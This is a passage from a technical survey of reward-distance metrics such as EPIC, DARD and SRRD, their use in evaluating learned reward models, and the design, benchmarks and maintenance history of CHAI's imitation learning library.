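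Their alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), averages over next states that follow from the observed ones. Because the averages no longer involve the same set of states, some shaping remains, and SRRD adds four more terms to remove it. Two of these terms still need transitions that may be missing from the data, but the sample is likely to contain at least some of those transitions.

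If no transition the dynamics allow is missing, the relative error from leftover shaping is at most M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC, where M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward. These bounds make SRRD look somewhat better than it is, because the relative error is the leftover shaping divided by a limit that grows with the number of terms in the formula, and SRRD has eight terms while the others have four.

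Nyanhongo and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of it on a 20 × 20 grid. The correct distance between the two is 0, and SRRD approached it faster than DARD or EPIC as they sampled more transitions. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, fewer than 10% of all conceivable transitions appeared, and EPIC did hardly better than correlation without canonicalisation.

They also used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories, by comparing reward functions computed for each set. The tests covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. The median gain over EPIC was a little over two percentage points. They didn't test whether the distances predict how well a policy will do, which is a different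 task. SRRD also takes much more computation than EPIC. With the usual two batches of samples, the computation grows with N_V × N_M² for SRRD and DARD, but with N_V × N_M for EPIC.

### Scoring vision and language models

Despite these alternatives, researchers still use EPIC to score new kinds of reward model. One kind uses a vision-language model, which represents images and text in the same space, and takes the similarity between a camera image and a written goal as the reward. Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, adjusted such a model to respect simple facts about a task, such as that a pole leaning left is no better than one leaning right by the same angle. They had first used ground-truth rewards to bring the model to partial competence, but they used none in this adjustment.

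| Task | EPIC distance before | EPIC distance after |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | 0.311 | 0.233 |
| Reach (moving a robot arm) | 0.344 | 0.313 |
| ReposeCube (turning a cube in a robot hand) | 0.296 | 0.261 |

The CartPole change corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.63 to 0.85, and the Reach change to a rise from 0.76 to 0.80. Policies also learned faster on the adjusted rewards in all four tasks, so performance improved as EPIC distance fell. Koussios and colleagues left out a humanoid task used in earlier work because it has no well-defined ground-truth reward to measure against.

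Researchers have also applied EPIC to reward models built from language models. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced RewardPrediction, a benchmark of 2,454 trajectories from five text environments, such as household chores and online shopping. At each step, a model reads the goal and the history and estimates how close the agent is to finishing. The benchmark compares these estimates with the true progress.

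Shen and colleagues skip canonicalisation and use the Pearson distance alone, following a 2023 paper by Rocamonde and co-authors that simplified EPIC for rewards that depend only on the state. If R(s, a, s′) is R(s), canonicalisation cancels R(s) and adds γR(s′) minus a constant. EPIC is then the Pearson distance between the two rewards at the next state.

The benchmark also differs from EPIC by computing a distance for each trajectory and then averaging the results. A model can therefore use a different scale in every trajectory without penalty, whereas EPIC allows only one scale for the whole reward function. The formula is also undefined for a failed trajectory on its own, because the true reward is 0 throughout.

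A model trained only on the shopping tasks had an EPIC distance of 0.242 on shopping but 0.707, the value for no correlation, on household chores. An existing critic model averaged 0.738, slightly worse than no correlation. A model trained on all five environments averaged 0.282. Shen and colleagues' method, which was not trained on the benchmark, had a distance 60% below the critic's. It also raised a planning agent's success rate on the household tasks by about 22 percentage points.

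These models estimate progress on a task. Chatbot reward models score the quality of answers. Nyanhongo and colleagues suggest that distances between such rewards might in future be used to distinguish criteria such as bias, safety and reasoning.

### When distance does not predict success

The largest test of whether EPIC distance predicts success gave a negative result. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions as code. The system trains a policy on each one, and the language model then revises the best based on the results. The study measured the EPIC distance between each round's best reward and the environment's reference reward, which is hidden from the language model. It covered four systems on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark and four simulated movement tasks from MuJoCo, with ten runs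 of five rounds for each.

The rewards resembled the reference. On the robot-arm tasks, rewards from three systems had distances of about 0.2 and those from the fourth about 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But successive rounds didn't bring them closer. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of system and robot-arm task and rose in ten.

A smaller EPIC distance didn't predict a higher benchmark score. If it had, the correlation between them would have been strongly negative. It was −0.08 across the robot-arm tasks and +0.08 across the movement tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on individual tasks.

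Narrow coverage may be part of the reason. The study took its 1,024 transitions from competent policies, which resembles the expert coverage under which Mirage went undetected. A policy trained from scratch visits many states that a competent one never does, and the rewards there can decide whether it learns at all. The study also used only 128 samples for canonicalisation, compared with 32,768 in the original experiments, which makes the estimates noisier. Still, narrow coverage doesn't always eliminate the relationship, since the four learned rewards in PointMaze were ranked correctly under expert coverage.

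A mismatch between the benchmark score and the reference reward explains less. The two differ on the robot-arm tasks, where the score is the share of episodes in which the arm succeeds at any step, while the reference reward also gives credit for partial progress such as reaching and grasping. But they are close on the movement tasks. The simulated cheetah's score is the distance it runs, and its reference reward is forward speed minus a penalty for effort. If the mismatch were the main cause, the movement tasks should have shown a clear negative correlation.

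The choice of rewards probably matters more. In one round shown in the study, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%, but the EPIC analysis included only the best reward from each round. The published systems had also reached their ceiling on six of the ten robot-arm tasks, which left little difference in scores to predict. In PointMaze, EPIC succeeded by distinguishing good rewards from bad ones, and this analysis left out most of the bad ones.

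EPIC ignores how shaping affects an agent's learning speed, which probably also weakened the correlation and would do so even with better sampling. Policies in the robot-arm and movement tasks were trained for only a million steps, with a learning algorithm that the researchers had deliberately kept modest. EPIC is the wrong tool for choosing which reward will train a policy fastest, but a weak correlation with such scores is poor evidence against using it to check whether two rewards express the same goal.

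The reference reward may itself be a bad guide to that goal. On two humanoid tasks outside the EPIC analysis, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned a similar reward. A reward that copied such a reference exactly would have an EPIC distance of 0 from it.

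## The imitation library: algorithms, design, benchmarks and use

The AIRL rewards in the original EPIC experiments came from an early version of the imitation library. A mistake in that code could have made the rewards poor for reasons unrelated to AIRL. In their 2022 paper on the library, Gleave and colleagues explain that small implementation details can greatly change how well an imitation learning algorithm performs. A researcher who compares a new method with a weak implementation of an old one may therefore report an improvement that isn't real. The library provides tested implementations of established algorithms for such comparisons.

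### The algorithms

CHAI highlighted two algorithms, GAIL and AIRL, when it announced the library in 2019. The 2022 version has seven, and imitation's *Release Notes* (2023) list an eighth, SQIL, as a beta feature of version 1.0.0.

| Algorithm | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations | Policy |
| DAgger | Demonstrations, an environment and an expert on call | Policy |
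| SQIL | Demonstrations and an environment | Policy |
| GAIL | Demonstrations and an environment | Policy |
| AIRL | Demonstrations and an environment | Policy and reward function |
| Density-based reward modelling | Demonstrations and an environment | Policy and reward function |
| Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Demonstrations and the exact transition dynamics | Policy and reward function |
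| Deep RL from human preferences | Comparisons between pairs of trajectory fragments, and an environment | Policy and reward function |

Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the expert's action in each state. It involves no reinforcement learning, but a small mistake can take the agent to a state unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is likely to be worse. DAgger runs the partly trained policy, collects the expert's actions for the states it reaches, and adds them to the training data. In benchmarks the expert is usually another trained policy, though version 1.0.0 of the library also lets a person supply the actions.

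SQIL (soft Q imitation learning) gives every demonstrated transition a reward of 1 and every transition the agent generates a reward of 0, then runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Density-based reward modelling, which Gleave and colleagues include as a simple baseline, gives higher rewards to transitions that resemble the demonstrations.

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which an agent would visit the same kinds of state as often as the expert did. Many policies may fit the demonstrations, so the method selects the most random one to assume as little as possible beyond the data. It works only for small problems with a finite list of states. The library's README, published under CHAI's GitHub account, HumanCompatibleAI, also lists SQIL as unsuitable for continuous actions.

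### Why AIRL gives a reusable reward

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) and AIRL both train a policy against a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability D that a transition came from the expert. The policy earns more reward for transitions with a higher D. Training alternates between the two, so the discriminator keeps learning from new transitions as the policy improves.

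In GAIL, a network produces a number L for each transition, and D = 1/(1 + e^(−L)). The source code in the imitation documentation derives the policy's reward from this as

R = −log(1 − D).

If training succeeds completely, the agent's transitions are indistinguishable from the expert's. The discriminator's output D is then 1/2 everywhere, and every transition earns the same reward of log 2, or about 0.69, so a second policy trained from scratch on that reward would learn nothing.

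AIRL builds the policy into the discriminator. According to imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, the formula is

D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a|s)),

where r is the learned reward and π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy takes action a in state s. When D is 1/2, r equals log π(a|s). Suppose that in some state an expert cyclist rides forward with probability 0.9 and back with probability 0.1, and the policy has learned to do the same. AIRL's reward is then −0.11 for riding forward and −2.30 for riding back, so it still ranks the two actions after the discriminator has stopped being able to separate agent from expert. The formula requires a policy that assigns a probability to each action, and the code rejects any other kind.

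A reward of this form still depends on the original environment, because it reflects which action was best under those dynamics. AIRL therefore splits r into a reward meant to transfer to other environments and a potential shaping term, γh(s′) − h(s), where h is a second learned function. The policy is trained on the sum, and afterwards the library returns only the first part. This works only if the user supplies a reward network with a separate shaping part. For GAIL, the library returns the same reward it used during training.

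The theory behind the split applies in fewer cases than imitation's documentation suggests. imitation's *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)* describes the AIRL reward as more generalisable to changed dynamics than GAIL's. But the proof that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant requires that reward to depend only on the state, as *AIRL*, in the documentation of the econirl software package, points out. The proof also assumes that the adversarial training reaches its optimum.

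### Learning from comparisons

The preference algorithm follows a 2017 method by Christiano and colleagues. The current policy produces trajectories, the library cuts them into fragments of 100 steps by default, and a judge says which of two fragments is better. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the learned rewards over the two fragments, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)).

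The reward network then trains to reduce the cross-entropy loss

−y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P),

where y is 1 if the judge prefers the first fragment, 0 if the judge prefers the second and 0.5 for a tie. If R₁ exceeds R₂ by 2, P is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the judge agrees and 2.13 if not. The policy trains on the updated reward, produces new trajectories, and the cycle repeats.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss, because the two fragments in each comparison have the same length. Comparisons therefore don't determine whether the rewards are positive or negative overall, which matters a great deal when episodes can end early.

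The choice of fragments also affects what the network learns. By default, the library picks them at random, so steps near the start and end of an episode appear less often, according to comments in the source code (imitation's *Learning reward models using preference comparisons*). In an episode of 200 steps, for example, a step in the middle is 100 times as likely as the first step to fall inside a randomly chosen fragment of 100 steps. Users can instead train several reward networks on different samples of the comparisons, then request new comparisons for the pairs of fragments on which the networks' predictions differ most.

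The library includes only a synthetic judge, despite the algorithm's name. imitation's *Preference Comparisons* says that human preferences "could be implemented here in the future", so users who want human answers have to write that part themselves. The synthetic judge computes each fragment's return under the ground-truth reward, then picks one at random with probabilities given by the same formula for P that the loss uses. Its mistakes therefore follow exactly the pattern that the algorithm assumes. People may err in other ways, so results with the synthetic judge are probably better than the same number of human answers would give.

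### Shared code and interchangeable parts

All the algorithms inherit from one base class, so a script that runs one needs few changes to run another. GAIL and AIRL also share a class called AdversarialTrainer, which contains the training loop. In each round, the loop trains the policy on the current reward and then updates the discriminator (twice by default) on equal numbers of expert and agent transitions. The two algorithms differ only in their discriminators and the rewards derived from them, so a comparison between them is less likely to reflect unrelated differences in the code.

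The library uses Stable-Baselines3, a separate collection of standard algorithms, for reinforcement learning. Users can choose any of its seven algorithms or supply their own. Four of the six older packages in Gleave and colleagues' comparison supported only one algorithm, TRPO. With such a package, a new method could beat GAIL merely because it used a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

AdversarialTrainer also has a debugging option that trains the policy on the ground-truth reward instead of the learned one. If the policy still fails, the fault is in policy training rather than the learned reward. Researchers can use this to catch some of the rollout method's false negatives, although a learned reward may need different settings from the true one.

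The library's automated tests run 98% of its code. They catch many programming errors, but code can pass every test and still train a poor policy, so Gleave and colleagues also ran benchmarks.

### Episodes that end early

Many standard environments end an episode as soon as the agent succeeds or fails. CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole, ends when the pole falls, and MountainCar ends when the car reaches the top of the hill. These rules speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, but they also reveal what the designer wanted. According to the imitation documentation, reward learning in either environment comes down to "a single bit: the sign of the reward". A constant reward of 1 per step teaches an agent to keep the pole up, because longer episodes earn more, while a constant reward of −1 teaches it to get the car up the hill quickly.

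Some algorithms have a built-in bias toward the episode length that happens to suit the environment. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is positive for any D between 0 and 1, so the policy gains from longer episodes whatever the discriminator has learned. The documentation cites an experiment by Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL reached a third of expert performance without seeing any demonstrations. The same bias would hurt its performance in an environment where finishing quickly is best. Two algorithms, or two versions of one algorithm, can therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to how well they learn from people.

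Kostrikov and colleagues proposed a correction for the bias, but according to the library's documentation, it only lets every algorithm exploit the leak equally. The library instead stops with an error if GAIL, AIRL or the preference algorithm encounters episodes of varying length. Behavioural cloning and DAgger are exempt because they learn from individual transitions and cannot exploit an episode's length. Users can override the error. The documentation says this is acceptable where the ending condition is trivial compared with the task, such as stopping when a robot falls over while it is meant to be solving a Rubik's cube, and that users who do so should disclose the leak prominently.

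CHAI's companion package, seals (Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications), provides environments without this problem. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) divides them into diagnostic tasks, which test one aspect of an algorithm at a time, and "renovated" versions of common benchmarks. One tool, described in seals' *Utilities*, moves the agent into an absorbing state when the episode would have ended. The agent stays there, with a reward of 0 by default, and the episode continues. Another tool, in the seals source code, hides the ending and restarts the task within the same episode. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, a constant reward of 1 adds up to 1,000 whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing from it.

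Rewards can also leak through the screen, because Atari games often show the score where a network could read it. HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* record that seals gained score masking for seven Atari games, but most of its Atari environments still show the score, according to its README as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. The renovated environments also let an agent observe everything the reward depends on, so the simulated robots, for example, always observe their own position.

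### The benchmarks

Gleave and colleagues tested four of the seven algorithms on five simulated robots from seals, with five random seeds for each combination. The table gives average returns for four of the robots. On the fifth, Swimmer, all four algorithms came within 8% of the expert's return.

| Policy | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −356 | −272 | −60 | −22 |
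| Expert | 2,408 | 3,465 | 2,631 | 2,673 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1,953 | 3,446 | 2,243 | 2,512 |
| DAgger | 2,321 | 4,172 | 442 | 2,669 |
| GAIL | 2,126 | 3,010 | 2,671 | 2,643 |
| AIRL | −110 | 3,444 | 2,675 | 722 |

Most results are close to the expert's, but AIRL failed on Ant and Walker, and DAgger failed on Hopper. Gleave and colleagues note that the original papers had not tested AIRL on Walker or DAgger on Hopper, so the algorithms themselves may do badly there. The original AIRL paper reported success on Ant, but used a custom version of the environment.

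This explanation is weak for DAgger, which trains in the same way as behavioural cloning but on more relevant data. Behavioural cloning reached 2,243 on the same task, so a poor choice of settings seems more likely.

Later results partly support that suspicion. Version 1.0.0 came with tuned settings, and imitation's *Benchmark Summary* reports ten runs for each combination of algorithm and environment, using newer versions of the environments. It scales the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1. AIRL scored 0.98 on Ant, so it can do well there after all, but only 0.46 on Walker. On Half Cheetah, where it had equalled the expert in 2022, it scored 0.63.

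DAgger's score on Hopper rose to 1.01, but the expert was much worse. DAgger's return was only 205, and CHAI's expert for the new environment averages 203, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Agent playing seals/Hopper-v1*, compared with 2,631 for the 2022 expert. The new environment doesn't seem to explain the drop, since an outside user's agent on Hugging Face reached 3,333 in it. The later benchmark shows that DAgger can copy a weak Hopper expert, which is an easier test than the one it failed.

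DAgger averaged 0.995 over the five robots, GAIL 0.94, behavioural cloning 0.93 and AIRL 0.79. Behavioural cloning, the simplest algorithm, did about as well as GAIL on these tasks and better than AIRL. These scores measure how well each algorithm's policy imitates the expert, but the main reason to use AIRL is the reward it learns. A good AIRL policy can come with a reward that fails to train new policies, as in PointMaze. Neither benchmark trains new policies on the learned rewards, and neither includes the preference algorithm.

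### Users and maintenance

Stable-Baselines3 dropped its own imitation algorithms in favour of the library. Gleave and Maximilian Ernestus worked on both projects, so this endorsement was not entirely independent. Researchers still take baselines from the library in 2026, including for *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* and *GRAIL*. CHAI also hosts trained policies that can serve as experts. A Hugging Face page from August 2026 lists 15,470 downloads in a month for one of them, a policy for a simple pendulum task. Automated tests can produce many such downloads, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people use the library.

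Development of imitation has slowed sharply. The first release, in May 2020, contained prototypes of AIRL, GAIL, behavioural cloning and DAgger. The library moved from TensorFlow to PyTorch in 2021 and added the preference algorithm in July 2022. In the 2022 paper, Gleave and colleagues counted 103 approved code contributions in six months, and no more than seven for any rival. According to a repository record from Ecosyste.ms, no contributions were merged in the year to August 2025.

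The latest release in these records is version 1.0.1, from 7 January 2025, and the code had not changed again by September 2025. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of imitation* shows that this version mainly fixed a bug that could put data on the wrong device in a computer with more than one. The repository had 95 open items in August 2025. That figure probably includes both issues (bug reports and requests) and proposed code changes, since RepositoryStats (2025) had counted 73 open issues and 19 open proposed changes early that year. Users opened nine new issues in the year to August 2025, and only one of them had been resolved.

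The preference algorithm's accuracy figure has a small known fault. It counts a tie as a preference for the second fragment, which a comment in the code describes as misleading. The fault doesn't affect the loss, so it doesn't change the learned reward.

Even so, researchers had few alternatives. In March 2025, *Introducing CleanIL for Imitation and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presented a rival library and called imitation "the only well-maintained library we could find", though imitation's code had not changed for almost three months. In 2022, its most widely used competitors mostly offered one or two algorithms each, and the code released with the original GAIL and AIRL papers had not been updated for more than four years.

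The seals package has gone even longer without an update. Its last code change in the Ecosyste.ms record was in September 2023, and its README describes it as an early beta.

The imitation library has never included EPIC among its algorithms. EPIC's code is in a separate CHAI repository, evaluating-rewards, which last changed in October 2023, according to a June 2025 record from Ecosyste.ms. Researchers who learn a reward with imitation and want to measure its EPIC distance from another reward have to connect the two packages themselves or reimplement the calculation.
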